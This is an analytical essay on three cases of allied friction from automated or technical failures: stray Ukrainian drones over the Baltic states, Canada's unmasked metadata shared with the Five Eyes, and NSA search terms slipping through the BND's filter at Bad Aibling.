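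Estonians noticed that Kyiv responded differently to Finland. Chmielewski (2026), in *Estonia*, an OSW analysis from late April, wrote that Kyiv had apologised to Finland at once but played down the Baltic incidents, and that Estonia had still not received a satisfactory explanation for Auvere. Chmielewski saw a pattern of Kyiv paying less attention to the feelings of countries it does not regard as priority partners. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy also annoyed Estonia by publicly suggesting that Russia was preparing to attack the Baltic states, which Estonian intelligence did not believe. The damage at Auvere was slight, so Tallinn was irritated mostly by how Ukraine talked about it.

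On 7 May two drones crossed from Russia into Latvia, and one exploded at an oil depot in Rēzekne, nearly 50 kilometres from the border. The explosion damaged four empty tanks, according to Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) describes how Latvian officials avoided confirming where the drones came from for several days, although they reportedly had evidence, until Ukraine acknowledged the drones and apologised. Meanwhile, Latvia's foreign ministry summoned the Russian chargé d'affaires because the drones had arrived from Russian territory.

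The incident helped bring down Latvia's government, in a dispute over why Latvia had failed to stop the drone rather than why Ukraine had launched it. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa complained that the military had not deployed anti-drone systems fast enough, and Defence Minister Andris Sprūds lost his post on 10 May. His party then withdrew its support from the coalition, and Siliņa resigned on 14 May. The coalition was already divided over national security, and an election was four months away.

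Tension peaked over the next fortnight. On 15 May Finnish authorities told 1.8 million people in and around Helsinki to stay indoors and closed the capital's airport, though Meduza reported that the armed forces later found no violation of Finnish airspace. On 20 May a drone alert sent Lithuanian members of parliament into an underground shelter, but the authorities could not confirm where that drone came from.

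Between these two alarms, on 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on NATO's Baltic air policing mission shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over southern Estonia. NATO told Reuters that the mission had never before fired a missile in defence of the alliance. In March Estonia had chosen not to shoot down Ukrainian drones. Defence Minister Hanno Pevkur explained then that shooting towards Russia might give Moscow grounds to claim that Estonia had started a war, according to BB.LV's *Estonia Explained Its Refusal to Shoot Down Ukrainian Drones in Its Airspace* (2026). After the May shootdown, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, apologised to Pevkur personally, the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT (2026) reported.

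The incursions continued into the autumn. On the night before 11 November, while Ukrainian drones were setting fire to the port area at Ust-Luga, alerts sent people to shelter in all three Baltic states. One warning covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000. NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania, according to Euronews' *'A restless and difficult night' in the Baltics* (2026).

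### Estonia's count

On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reported figures from Martin Herem, by then Estonia's defence minister. Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace 39 times on 12 days. Six had fallen on Estonian territory, although the article lists only five. Most of the others had left within minutes. Herem said that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia over the same period.

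If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than about 2 per cent of the drones entered Estonia and no more than 0.3 per cent came down there. If it means 5,000, the shares are about 0.8 and 0.12 per cent. The true share of drones that went astray must be higher, because the count leaves out those that entered only Latvia, Lithuania or Finland, and those that got lost inside Russia. Estonia probably missed some as well, since its radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. The wreckage of one drone was found near Aakre in August, and Estonia does not know when that drone arrived.

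As with the Patriots in 2003, a small error rate produced many incidents because there were so many flights. All the entries in an eight-month period fell on just 12 days, with an average of more than three on each. This clustering does not identify the cause, because heavy jamming on particular nights, a mistake in a route shared by several drones, or a few very large raids would each produce it.

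Herem treated the proportion as a reason to believe Ukraine's account. If Ukraine had routinely sent drones through Estonia, far more than 39 would have appeared, so the proportion is good evidence that it did not. It is much weaker evidence of how careful Ukraine was with routes near Estonia.

### Why the drones strayed

Ukraine says Russia diverted the drones on purpose. Heorhii Tykhyi, the foreign ministry spokesperson, told Reuters that Kyiv had intelligence to this effect and that "these are not just abstract claims on our side". Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, has argued the same. An adviser to Lithuania's president said only that it was possible.

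This explanation claims both that Russian interference pushed the drones off course and that Russia wanted them to end up in NATO countries. Baltic and Finnish officials widely accept the first claim, which fits what is known of Russian defences. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung thinks that claims of systematic Russian takeovers are probably exaggerated, and that most strays probably resulted from navigation errors caused by disruption. After the August 2025 crash, the head of Estonian military intelligence, Colonel Ants Kiviselg, said that Russia was jamming signals to protect important sites and was not specifically targeting Estonia or NATO, according to TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia*. Even Zelenskyy, who accuses Russia of altering the drones' course, said in June that there had been only "isolated cases", as reported in European Pravda's *Zelenskyy explains how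 Ukraine can help Baltic states deal with stray drones* (2026).

The weaker claim seems safer without access to the intelligence. A commander defending a port needs the drone to miss and may not care where it goes. He might prefer to push it west, since he would lose nothing by doing so, but it would be very hard to prove this preference from wreckage in an Estonian field.

Some of the possible causes Herem listed involve no electronic interference, such as human or technical errors in setting the routes and physical damage from Russian air defences. A wrongly set route would be Ukraine's fault alone. Herem also had no confirmed explanation for one drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia and reached Krabi, in southern Estonia, on 11 November.

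The most damaging explanation came from a senior Swedish military source, who told Reuters that Ukraine was deliberately flying drones close to the Baltic states' borders with Russia because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied this and said that Kyiv chooses flight paths that minimise the threat to its Baltic allies.

The Swedish charge concerns integrity trust, because it would mean that Ukraine knowingly transferred risk to its partners without asking them. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately used flight paths through Estonian airspace, and the surviving drone parts offered no evidence to the contrary. But Herem's findings do not fully settle the charge, because a route can run close to the border without crossing it. The targets also make intent harder to judge, since any drone bound for Ust-Luga eventually has to approach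 Estonia.

The planned routes would do much to settle this, because an investigator could compare them with safer alternatives available at the time. Ukraine holds those records and has an obvious military reason to guard them. An Estonian opposition politician, Alexander Chaplygin, complained that Ukraine "does not even notify us" when it launches drones in Estonia's direction, according to Veridica's *Did Ukraine intentionally violate NATO airspace* (2026). Ukraine may have a similar reason for keeping quiet before each attack, since advance notice would help Estonia prepare its alerts but could also alert Russia if it leaked.

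### How Russia can use a friend's error

Russia can benefit from a stray drone whether or not it intended the drone to stray. The interference protects a port, and the crash gives Russian officials an incident to use politically. On 19 May Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukrainian drone forces were stationed at Latvian bases, and added that the locations of Latvia's "decision-making centers" were well known. Former president Dmitry Medvedev suggested that the Baltic states should invoke Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause, against Ukraine. These messages contradict each other, since the first treats Latvia as Ukraine's accomplice and the second as its victim, but either could make Latvians question whether helping Ukraine is worth the trouble.

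Moscow kept up the accusations. Nikolaev (2026), in *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии*, an article for the Russian state outlet Vesti, presented Herem's figure of 39 alongside a Russian diplomat's claim that Estonia lets Ukraine use its airspace for attacks. Herem had cited the figure as a reason to trust Ukraine, but it also helped Russia allege collusion. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung calls the diplomat's claim implausible because the Baltic states would need their NATO allies' agreement to make such an arrangement.

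Analysts disagree about what Russia hopes to achieve. Writing for a Ukrainian defence site, Šimonis (2026) argues in *Drones over Baltics* that Moscow wants to frighten Europeans into restraining Ukraine's strikes, reduce support for Ukraine, and prepare a justification for possible action against the Baltic states. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung thinks the accusations are mainly for Russians at home, who might otherwise ask why their government cannot protect its own ports. Both explanations could be true, since the accusations reach both Europeans and Russians.

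There were signs of resentment in the Baltic states, although it is hard to say how much was new. Šimonis summed up the complaint as "we are helping Ukraine, why are they doing this to us", and said that it came mostly from people who already opposed the aid. Estonian opposition politicians used the incursions to attack their own government, much as Latvian politicians had. Tsahkna warned that Russia might take control of a Ukrainian drone and send it somewhere it would kill civilians, according to Hourani's *Estonia tells Kyiv to tighten drone control*.

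Baltic governments largely blamed Russia for the drone crashes, which could prevent a quarrel with Ukraine that would benefit Russia. But blaming Russia for every stray drone gives Ukraine less reason to look for faults in its own routes and equipment, and the public learns little about how many strays Ukraine could have avoided. Estonia tried to avoid this problem by blaming Russia for the war while pressing Ukraine about the drones.

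### Tighter control and kill switches

Estonia did not ask Ukraine to stop its strikes on Russia. RazomUA's *Russia Directs Drones at NATO, but Estonia Won't Ask Kyiv to Stop* (2026) reports that Tsahkna told the Financial Times that the drones falling on NATO territory were "a price worth paying" for the destruction of Russian refineries and military bases. But Pevkur said in May that Ukraine's easiest way to keep its drones out of Estonia was to control them better. He told the Kyiv Independent that he said so publicly because there was "no need to jeopardize the support of Estonians to Ukraine". Poland's defence minister also told Ukraine to be more precise.

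Estonia's most specific idea was a kill switch, a control that stops a system at once, on command or when a preset condition is met. Here it would destroy a drone that had left its course. Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026) reports that the two defence ministers had already discussed self-destruction systems and different flight paths before the hit on Rēzekne. It is unclear whether Estonia wanted a new device or better use of an existing one. Inbox.eu quoted Pevkur as saying that the drones "are equipped with so-called kill switches", but Via Baltica described the switches as an improvement that Estonia expected Ukraine to make.

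The jamming and spoofing that can send a drone off course also make a kill switch less reliable, whether the switch is triggered by an operator or automatically. An operator must know that the drone has strayed and still have a radio link to it, hundreds of kilometres away and possibly amid heavy jamming. An automatic switch needs no link, but the drone has to detect its own error, and a spoofed receiver may indicate that it is on course.

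Designers could reduce this problem by having the drone compare its satellite position with its inertial one and destroy itself when the two differ too much. A stricter limit on that difference would keep more stray drones out of Estonia, but Ukraine would lose some drones that might have recovered and reached their targets. Self-destruct mechanisms can also fail, as the one on the S-300 missile that hit Przewodów did, and even when they work, debris falls to the ground.

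Moving the planned route further from the border is a simpler precaution. It leaves room for error, whatever the cause, and doesn't depend on any device working under attack. But the longer route may use more fuel, make surprise harder or expose the drones to more Russian air defences, and it cannot help much in the last stretch before Ust-Luga.

Ukraine instead offered to send experts to help the Baltic states detect and stop drones. Zelenskyy announced on 13 May that specialists were going to Latvia and Lithuania, according to Babel's *Estonia shoots down drone over its territory for the first time*. Pevkur first responded by asking what exactly the Ukrainians meant. Better defences in Estonia would not reduce the number of drones arriving there, and they would leave Estonia, the injured party, with much of the work and expense.

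The offer was still valuable, because the incursions had exposed gaps that Russian drones could also use, and few countries know as much as Ukraine about closing them. Lithuania invited Ukrainian specialists and began to develop its anti-drone plans with their help.

Communication seems to have improved too. Lithuania and Ukraine opened a joint investigation into the March crash, a kind of access that Poland and Ukraine never agreed on after Przewodów. By late May, a Ukrainian military source described a "serious" investigation into how Russia was diverting the drones. A Ukrainian official told the Kyiv Independent that Kyiv was in "daily contact" with its Baltic allies about the incidents and possible preventive measures, but would not specify the measures.

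### Cooperation after the incidents

Within weeks of the shootdown, the partners were working together more closely than before. On a tour of the region, Ukraine's prime minister, Yuliia Svyrydenko, reached a defence technology agreement with Lithuania, the first of its kind between Ukraine and a NATO country. It covers joint production of naval drones and interceptor drones, which destroy other drones. She reached a similar understanding with Latvia, and on 2 June she agreed with Estonia to expand cooperation on unmanned systems, as described in Euromaidan Press' *Svyrydenko and Michal expand drone cooperation* (2026).

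The most striking change was in Latvia, where a Ukrainian drone had helped to bring down one government and the next turned to Ukraine for advice. *Ukrainian Drone Veterans Head to Baltics* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that the new prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, argued that Ukraine had the world's most advanced practical experience of drone warfare, and that Ukrainian frontline experts were due in Latvia in mid-June to assess its air defences. In August Kulbergs, Estonia's prime minister and the presidents of Lithuania and Finland travelled to Kyiv for a summit with Zelenskyy. A photograph published with Reuters' *Baltic nations briefly issue drone alerts as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) shows them taking selfies together.

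The Baltic states already had good reasons to want Ukrainian drone technology, and Estonia and Ukraine had signed a letter of intent on defence industry cooperation on 25 April, before the worst of the incursions. The stray drones probably made the need more urgent, and cooperation probably gave leaders a constructive way to respond. Zelenskyy presented a "drone deal" as something that could cover stray drones as well as sales.

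Ukraine's partners also had unusually strong reasons to forgive it, in the game theorists' sense of returning to cooperation without full retaliation. Ukraine was attacking a country they feared, and each successful strike helped them too. The drones had so far damaged little more than a chimney, some oil tanks and a car. A partner could not count on the same patience if its automated system had killed people in neighbouring countries or brought those countries no benefit.

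Estonian public support for Ukraine appears to have held up. In a poll that the defence ministry commissioned in March, 67 per cent of respondents supported continued aid to Ukraine, according to Ukrinform's *Poll* (2026). The first crashes happened that month, so the figure is mainly useful as a baseline. The Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Survey* (2026), published on 3 August, found support for Ukraine's membership of the European Union unchanged at 60 per cent. Fewer people than before were willing to contribute personally to Ukraine's reconstruction, which might reflect the drones or just the length of the war. The polls do not isolate the effect of the incursions or cover Latvia, where the political damage was greatest. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, thought in the spring that the effect was still limited but was sure that opinions would shift "if it keeps happening".

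The incursions continued. Kyiv Independent's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* described another entry into Estonia on 1 September, and Herem's count runs to 27 November. By early December there was no public sign that Ukraine had fitted new kill switches, changed its navigation equipment or moved its routes. It may have done so quietly, because announcing a fix would help Russia defeat it. The later incursions show only that any fix was incomplete. Without knowing how many drones Ukraine launched each month, nobody outside the two militaries can tell whether the share that strayed rose or fell.

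The visible changes were on the Baltic side. Estonia switched on its first fixed drone sensors along the Russian border on 30 May and planned to cover the whole border by the end of the year. Lithuania had already set aside €500 million to improve detection by 2030. Herem said in December that Estonia still needed more sensors, and that keeping its anti-drone weapons ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people. He did not think it reasonable to call up reservists for that in peacetime.

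## Canada's unmasked metadata and the Five Eyes

In spring 2014, Canada stopped sending some intelligence data to its closest allies because its software had failed to hide details that could identify Canadians. The failure left no physical evidence and probably went on for years before anyone noticed. It exposed Canada's own citizens, and its allies' only part was receiving the data.

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, calls the Five Eyes the world's "longest-standing and closest intelligence-sharing alliance". The other members are the equivalent agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Canadian law forbids CSE from targeting Canadians or anyone in Canada, and the five partners have pledged not to target one another's communications. However, the Office of the CSE Commissioner acknowledges in its *Highlights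 of Reports Submitted to the Minister in 2015–2016* that each partner is an agency of a sovereign state and may depart from the agreements in exceptional circumstances.

### Metadata and minimisation

Metadata is information that identifies, describes or routes a communication, such as a phone number, an e-mail address or the time of a call. It doesn't include what was said or written, but analysts can use it to work out whom a target talks to and how often. CSE inevitably collects some metadata about Canadians, because their calls and internet traffic travel over the same networks as everyone else's. Before sharing it, CSE has to mask the details that could identify Canadians, a step called minimisation.

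The invented record below shows a call from Ottawa to London. The last column shows what can happen if CSE's equipment starts recording an extra field and nobody updates the masking software to account for it.

| Field | As collected | Masked correctly | Masked by outdated software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:05 | 14:05 | 14:05 |
| Caller | 1-613-555-0142 | 1-613-555-xxxx | 1-613-555-xxxx |
| Number called | 44-20-7946-0123 | 44-20-7946-0123 | 44-20-7946-0123 |
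| Number billed (new field) | 1-613-555-0142 | 1-613-555-xxxx | 1-613-555-0142 |

Correct masking lets a partner's analyst see only that someone in the Ottawa area called a London number, but outdated software also reveals the caller's full number.

### How the masking failed

The Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Communications Security Establishment Commissioner Annual Report 2014-2015* (2015) described the failure only in general terms. A secret March 2015 review, now public in the same collection of court documents, explains much more.

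CSE began masking phone metadata for its partners in 2005, using scripts, short programs that altered particular fields in each record. Over the years CSE upgraded its collection equipment, which added some fields and displaced others, but it did not reliably update the scripts. When staff investigated anomalies in 2013, they found that the scripts consistently masked only two of the fields that needed masking.

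The automation was rule-based, and the scripts apparently did what their programmers wrote them to do. The failure was mostly organisational. Staff who maintained the scripts heard about equipment changes informally, and no central authority tested the results. CSE monitored the flow of data to partners but did not check the scripts' output.

CSE began sharing internet metadata in 2009. Partners could run automated searches of CSE's data, and CSE had to make sure that their search terms concerned foreigners abroad. In March 2014, it discovered that it had not been validating the terms properly or masking everything in the results. BCCLA, a civil liberties association in British Columbia that obtained the documents through a lawsuit, reports that the results included IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, and that the unlawful sharing lasted from 2009 to spring 2014.

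CSE suspended both flows in March and April 2014. Its public annual report for 2022–23 dates the discovery to 2014 and describes the suspension as immediate. The secret review shows that several months passed between the first anomalies in the phone data and the suspension. CSE may have needed that time to understand the fault, but "immediate" overstates how quickly it acted.

CSE never established how much unmasked metadata had reached its partners. It examined a sample of phone records from two days in 2013 but could not say whether the sample was representative. Checking every record would have taken months and still left large gaps. For the internet searches, CSE lacked complete records of what it had shared. It thought it had probably not shared Canadians' details this way, but could not confirm this.

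### The Commissioner's findings and the delay in telling the public

The CSE Commissioner independently reviewed whether the agency obeyed the law. Jean-Pierre Plouffe, a retired judge who then held the post, was already examining CSE's use of metadata when the agency told him about the fault. A written directive from the defence minister required CSE to mask Canadians' details before sharing metadata. Plouffe found that CSE had breached both the directive and its own policy.

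He also criticised the directive, which, according to the Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Highlights of Reviews and Reports Submitted to the Minister in 2014–2015*, left key terms undefined and was unclear about how its privacy rules applied to some kinds of sharing. These flaws may help explain the confusion over internet searches, but they are a poor excuse for the failure to mask phone data, since CSE had been masking such data for years and knew it had to.

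Plouffe later concluded that CSE had broken the National Defence Act and, consequently, the Privacy Act (Office of the CSE Commissioner, *Commissioner Plouffe's report is tabled in Parliament*, 2016). The National Defence Act required CSE to protect Canadians' privacy and follow the minister's directions. He believed that CSE had not acted intentionally, but found that it had failed to exercise due diligence.

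No Commissioner had previously found that CSE had broken the law in the office's 20-year history. Bill Robinson, who researches the agency, observed in Lux Ex Umbra's *CSE Commissioner* (2016) that earlier unintentional violations had not counted as non-compliance, and that the lack of due diligence seemed to have made the difference. Plouffe faulted CSE's competence, not its integrity, but he did not accept accident as an excuse when the agency had failed to check its own system.

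CSE told the Commissioner, the minister and the partner agencies that it had stopped sharing the data, and Plouffe repeatedly praised its cooperation. The public did not learn of the suspension until 28 January 2016, almost two years later. In August 2014, after the sharing had stopped, a ministerial statement (Government of Canada, 2014) still cited an earlier Commissioner's finding that CSE had "substantial controls" on sharing with its partners.

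Plouffe had sent his annual report to the minister in June 2015. Governments normally released these reports between June and August. Robinson argued in Lux Ex Umbra's *2014-15 Annual Report* (2016) that the government of the day wanted to keep this one out of an election campaign. The timing fits his explanation but does not prove it. On the day of publication, CSE gave its first technical briefing to the media.

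### Why the party at fault stopped sharing

CSE suspended the sharing because it could no longer be sure that it was sending metadata lawfully, and it could not reliably retrieve what it had already sent. Once it knew about the fault, it could not have called further transfers accidental. Canada had not caught an ally misusing the data, though that could be inferred from The Intercept's *Canada Cuts Off Some Intelligence Sharing With U.S*, which attributed the suspension to fear for Canadians' privacy.

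CSE suspended the sharing of only certain kinds of metadata, and the alliance's other work continued. The partners still lost a source of intelligence through no fault of their own. The effect on them is unclear because neither CSE nor the Commissioner explained at the time how the partners used the data or how losing it might affect their work.

CSE was much less willing to stop sharing over a partner's mistakes. According to documents that BCCLA released, CSE told the Commissioner that it would not penalise partners that failed to comply with measures protecting Canadians, because doing so would have "a significant negative effect" on CSE. The partners also did not ask one another for evidence that they were following the rules. In January 2015 Plouffe went to Washington to seek assurances from the inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American member of the alliance,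 and said he was satisfied.

This makes the suspension weaker evidence of how the Five Eyes handle errors than it first appears. Canada could admit its own mistake without accusing anyone. If the NSA had mishandled Canadian data, suspending sharing would have been a rebuke to a far more powerful ally that CSE depends on.

### Was the harm low?

The defence minister, Harjit Sajjan, blamed "technical deficiencies", according to Vanguard. He said the privacy impact was low because the metadata contained no names and not enough information on its own to identify individuals. A senior CSE official also called the impact low at the media briefing.

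Tamir Israel and Christopher Parsons disputed this in Just Security. They pointed out that the NSA and its British counterpart had large databases that could help identify the people behind anonymous records. A partner could also act on metadata without knowing anyone's name, and Canadians could not generally claim the protection of Canadian law once a foreign agency held their data. They also recalled a 2002 case, which did not involve this software, in which careless information-sharing with American agencies contributed to the wrongful rendition and torture of a Canadian citizen.

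CSE had left some fields completely unmasked. Israel and Parsons, writing before the secret review became public, had assumed that CSE's masking was too weak to withstand its allies' methods. These unmasked fields strengthen their objection to the minister's claim, because identifying a person from a complete phone number takes little skill. The Supreme Court of Canada had also ruled in 2014 that anonymity online can deserve constitutional protection, so an IP address was not harmless just because it came without a name.

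Several facts suggest that few people suffered. The partners had promised not to target Canadians, the NSA restricted access to unmasked data, and no public evidence links this failure to the mistreatment of any individual. CSE also maintained, based on its sample, that unmasked records were a small part of what it shared. But CSE shared so much data that even a small part could include many records, and the Commissioner's staff thought the phone data might have included a significant amount of identifying information. Since CSE couldn't work out how many people it had exposed or for how long, the minister had little basis for calling the overall impact low, and his critics couldn't show that it was high.

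### How sharing resumed

CSE first tried to repair the masking with rules that directly addressed the original fault. An instruction issued in September 2014 and revised in January 2015 required staff to halt the flow of affected phone data whenever collection equipment changed, and to restart it only after updating and testing the software. Compliance staff also had to check a sample from every data format by hand every 30 days.

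The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) eventually adopted a different design, which it calls "query-in-place". The database stays under CSE's control, and analysts at partner agencies submit queries for specific data. Each query must identify its target and explain what information it should return and why that information has foreign intelligence value. Queries must not be directed at a Canadian or anyone in Canada. Before submitting queries, analysts must complete training and pass a test on Canada's rules. CSE's *Sharing metadata with the Five Eyes cryptologic community* describes the queries as predefined and checked against legal and policy requirements, and rates the remaining privacy risk as "Low-Moderate".

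CSE piloted the system from November 2021 to December 2022 and adopted it as its standard method in January 2023, almost nine years after the suspension. Anita Anand, then Canada's defence minister, told Global News that threats from China and Russia made sharing with the Five Eyes very important, and that it would stay within the law (*Canada's cyber intelligence agency logged 137 'privacy incidents' in 2022*, 2023).

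### Bulk transfer against checked queries

When an agency shares data in bulk, one outdated script can expose every Canadian whose details appear in an unmasked field. Suppose CSE sends 10 million records a day, and one in 1,000 contains a Canadian number that the script fails to mask. That would expose 10,000 records a day, or a million if CSE found the fault after 100 days. The partners would have copies of all of them, even if no one had looked at them.

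Suppose instead that partners submit 1,000 queries a day. If the check wrongly lets through one query in 100, and each of those returns 50 records about Canadians, the system exposes 500 records a day, or 50,000 over the same 100 days. These figures are invented, and a few very broad queries could reverse the result. But even if the check fails completely, CSE releases only what partners ask for. If CSE logs each query and its results, it can later find out what it released and to whom, which it could not do in 2014.

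Queries alone provide little protection. Under the old internet system, partners were already searching CSE's data instead of receiving all of it, but CSE did not check their search terms properly or keep complete records. The improvement comes from checking the search terms and logging the searches.

Checking can fail because software or a person has to recognise which search terms belong to Canadians. A phone number with a Canadian area code is easy to identify, but an e-mail address ending in ".com" could belong to anyone. CSE's 2016 policy for its own analysts allowed them to assume that such an address was foreign unless they had information suggesting otherwise. Germany relied on a filter to make similar judgments about American search terms. Even a proper query about a foreign target can return the details of a Canadian who called that target. CSE says it added technical measures to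 reduce privacy risks, but it does not specify in its public description whether these include masking the results.

Under bulk sharing, Canada gave its allies the data and trusted them to use it properly. Under the new design, the allies have to tell Canada whom they are investigating and why, which may make them reluctant to use the system for their most sensitive cases. They presumably also lose some freedom to explore the data for patterns they did not know to ask about.

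Most of the public evidence about how well query-in-place works comes from CSE. Canada's Privacy Commissioner examined the plan before launch, and the office's six recommendations all asked CSE to explain concepts more clearly. CSE reported no privacy incidents during the 14-month pilot. Its definition of an incident includes even minor errors such as mislabelled data, but the count includes only errors that somebody detected. CSE says it continues to run compliance checks, but it also had a compliance process before 2014, and for years nobody used it to look at the masked records.

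## American search terms in a German listening station

For about a decade, the NSA sent search terms to a listening station that came under the control of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. The two agencies had agreed not to spy on Germans and to collect intelligence on other Europeans only for a few purposes, and a German filter was supposed to stop improper terms. Yet hundreds of the terms the NSA sent concerned Germans, and thousands concerned other European governments.

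Much of the public evidence comes from Kurt Graulich's 2015 report to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. Graulich, a former judge at the Federal Administrative Court, examined the terms the BND had rejected.

### The arrangement at Bad Aibling

The station, in the Bavarian town of Bad Aibling, intercepts international satellite communications, mostly from crisis regions such as Afghanistan and the Middle East. The United States gave it up in 2004 after half a century. The BND took over the antennas and, in return, shared what it collected with the NSA.

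The NSA supplied the station with selectors, search terms such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses that pick communications out of an intercepted stream. The BND checked each selector and loaded it into the collection system, which sent any matches to the NSA automatically. By 2013 the NSA had supplied some 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet identifiers, according to *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015). The second figure overstates the number of addresses because the BND needed a separate selector for each way computers can write the same address, up to about 20 for a single e-mail address. For example, the @ sign becomes "%40" in a web link.

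A memorandum of April 2002 required the BND and the NSA to obey both German and American law, and neither could ask the other to collect what its own law forbade. The station could target Europeans only on a few agreed subjects. Graulich read the memorandum as making each agency responsible for respecting the other's law, so the NSA could not submit any search terms it liked and leave the BND to remove the illegal ones.

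### What the filter caught and missed

At first, BND staff checked the selectors by hand. From June 2008 they used DAFIS, a rule-based filter that the BND had built mainly to keep protected Germans out of its own collection. DAFIS compared each selector with three sets of criteria.

The first stage blocked anything with an obvious German marker, such as the country code +49 or an address ending in ".de". The second used a list of foreign numbers and addresses that the BND knew belonged to Germans or to people living in Germany. Staff added to this list when they came across new cases, but nobody searched for them systematically. The third used a list of words and identifiers that staff had blocked to protect "German interests", a phrase that neither the law nor the BND had defined.

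The invented examples below show how the filter would have treated six selectors in early 2013.

| Selector | User | Result |
|---|---|---|
| anna@beispielfirma.de | A company in Germany | Blocked at stage 1 |
| a.vogel@example.com | A German aid worker in Kabul whose address the BND has listed | Blocked at stage 2 |
| t.keller@example.com | A German engineer in Kabul whom the BND does not know about | Accepted |
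| sales@aircraft.example | A European aircraft maker that staff have added to the list | Blocked at stage 3 |
| cabinet@ministere-exemple.fr | A French ministry | Accepted |
| Device number 490123456789012 | A Syrian with no link to Germany | Blocked at stage 1 by mistake |

The engineer's address contains nothing German, so no spelling rule could have caught it. The Syrian's phone could be mistaken for a German one because its serial number happens to begin with the digits of the German country code. Graulich found real cases of this kind, and also found that the BND had rejected many e-mail addresses for internet telephony only because they lacked a country ending and might have been German.

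DAFIS also filtered the communications that the selectors picked up, as Humanistische Union's *Datenverarbeitung des BND in Bad Aibling* explains. This second check could remove a call between a permitted target and a protected German, but it gave the French ministry little protection because it used the same criteria as the first.

Graulich had no doubt that the filter was technically reliable, but pointed out that it could remove only what the BND had programmed it to remove. That leaves the BND to explain why, for years, nobody added a general rule for European targets, which the memorandum had restricted since 2002.

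Such a rule would have been hard to write precisely. The memorandum permitted some European targets depending on the subject of the investigation, and an address does not show why someone wants to monitor it. A filter could have blocked every French ministry, including any the NSA was permitted to target, or passed those addresses to a person who knew why the NSA wanted to monitor them.

### What Graulich found

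Members of the Bundestag committee investigating NSA spying wanted to see the rejected selectors. The government refused and appointed Graulich instead, as Will recounts in *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND*, an interview with Graulich. He worked for almost four months in a BND building in Berlin. The BND's signals intelligence department classified the selectors using his criteria, and he then reviewed the results and changed some. He therefore had much better access than any outsider, but he depended heavily on the agency whose conduct was in question.

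The main list contained 39,082 selectors that the BND had rejected between 2005 and March 2015. Of these, 36,164 were for internet traffic and the rest for telephone traffic. According to *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND*, 62 per cent of the underlying identifiers belonged to government bodies in EU countries. Many were addresses in foreign ministries and embassies. Another 19 per cent belonged to Germans outside Europe. None belonged to German ministers or members of the Bundestag.

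The BND rejected less than half a per cent of the roughly 8.5 million selectors that the NSA had supplied by 2013. The list of rejected selectors contains only what the BND noticed, so this low rate does not show that the NSA almost always complied. A filter with fewer rules would have rejected fewer selectors and made the NSA appear more compliant.

The BND also did not always stop "rejected" selectors in time. *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* reports that 12 per cent of the selectors for EU governments had been active for up to 100 days and 87 per cent for longer. Graulich wrote that most of the selectors he examined had never gone into use. This is difficult to reconcile with those percentages, because the list included 22,024 internet selectors for EU governments, and together the two groups would make up 99 per cent of them, or about 21,800, more than half of the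 whole list.

The sources also disagree about how many German selectors had been active. *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* puts the number at around 250. Graulich counted at least 401 German identifiers, of which 140 were active for up to three months and 261 for longer. He had no data on duration for another 239. The main list contained about 980 identifiers belonging to Germans, so roughly four in ten had been in use before the BND recognised them. Graulich's conclusion that DAFIS had largely protected Germans therefore seems generous.

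Nobody can say how much the NSA learned from these selectors. The BND normally stored matches only briefly before sending them on, and it told Graulich that it generally could not tell whether a given selector had produced any. The station's location in the network limited the damage, because most communications within Europe travel by cable. A minister's address would usually have produced a match only when the minister communicated with someone in a region that relied on satellites.

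### Why it was more than a technical fault

The NSA chose the selectors, and some were plainly outside the agreement. NSA staff could recognise a German country code as easily as DAFIS could, so Graulich treated every selector that failed the first stage as a breach by the NSA. He was more lenient about the second and third stages because the NSA had never seen the BND's lists.

He judged the European selectors more severely. The NSA had submitted the addresses of entire office staffs in European governments, which he thought no reading of the memorandum could justify. According to BND staff, the Americans had proposed the wording that restricted European targets, so it is hard to believe the NSA misunderstood it.

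Graulich looked for a more innocent explanation. He suspected that American staff at Bad Aibling had checked the selectors and that the checks lapsed when those staff left in 2012, but the figures for January 2012 to July 2013 did not support this. The NSA did not accept his informal invitation to talk. He was left with evidence of repeated breaches but none of the NSA's motives. He declined to call the selectors for German companies industrial espionage because a firm that builds tunnels or reinforced structures may interest an intelligence agency for military reasons.

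*New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* suggests that the NSA may have wanted to know what European officials were discussing with people in crisis regions. This would explain why the NSA sent such addresses to a satellite station, but most of them would still fall outside the memorandum.

The BND had early warning of the problem. In late 2005 its staff noticed phone numbers belonging to EADS and Eurocopter, two European aerospace companies, and in January 2006 they stopped using all 74. The first recorded rejection of a European government's selector dates from July 2007. The BND mostly just marked such selectors "disapproved". It held no regular discussions with the NSA about them, and the NSA accepted the rejections without objecting. Some BND employees who worked on the project did not know the text of the memorandum. Graulich thought staff did not see a systematic breach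 because the early cases were so few.

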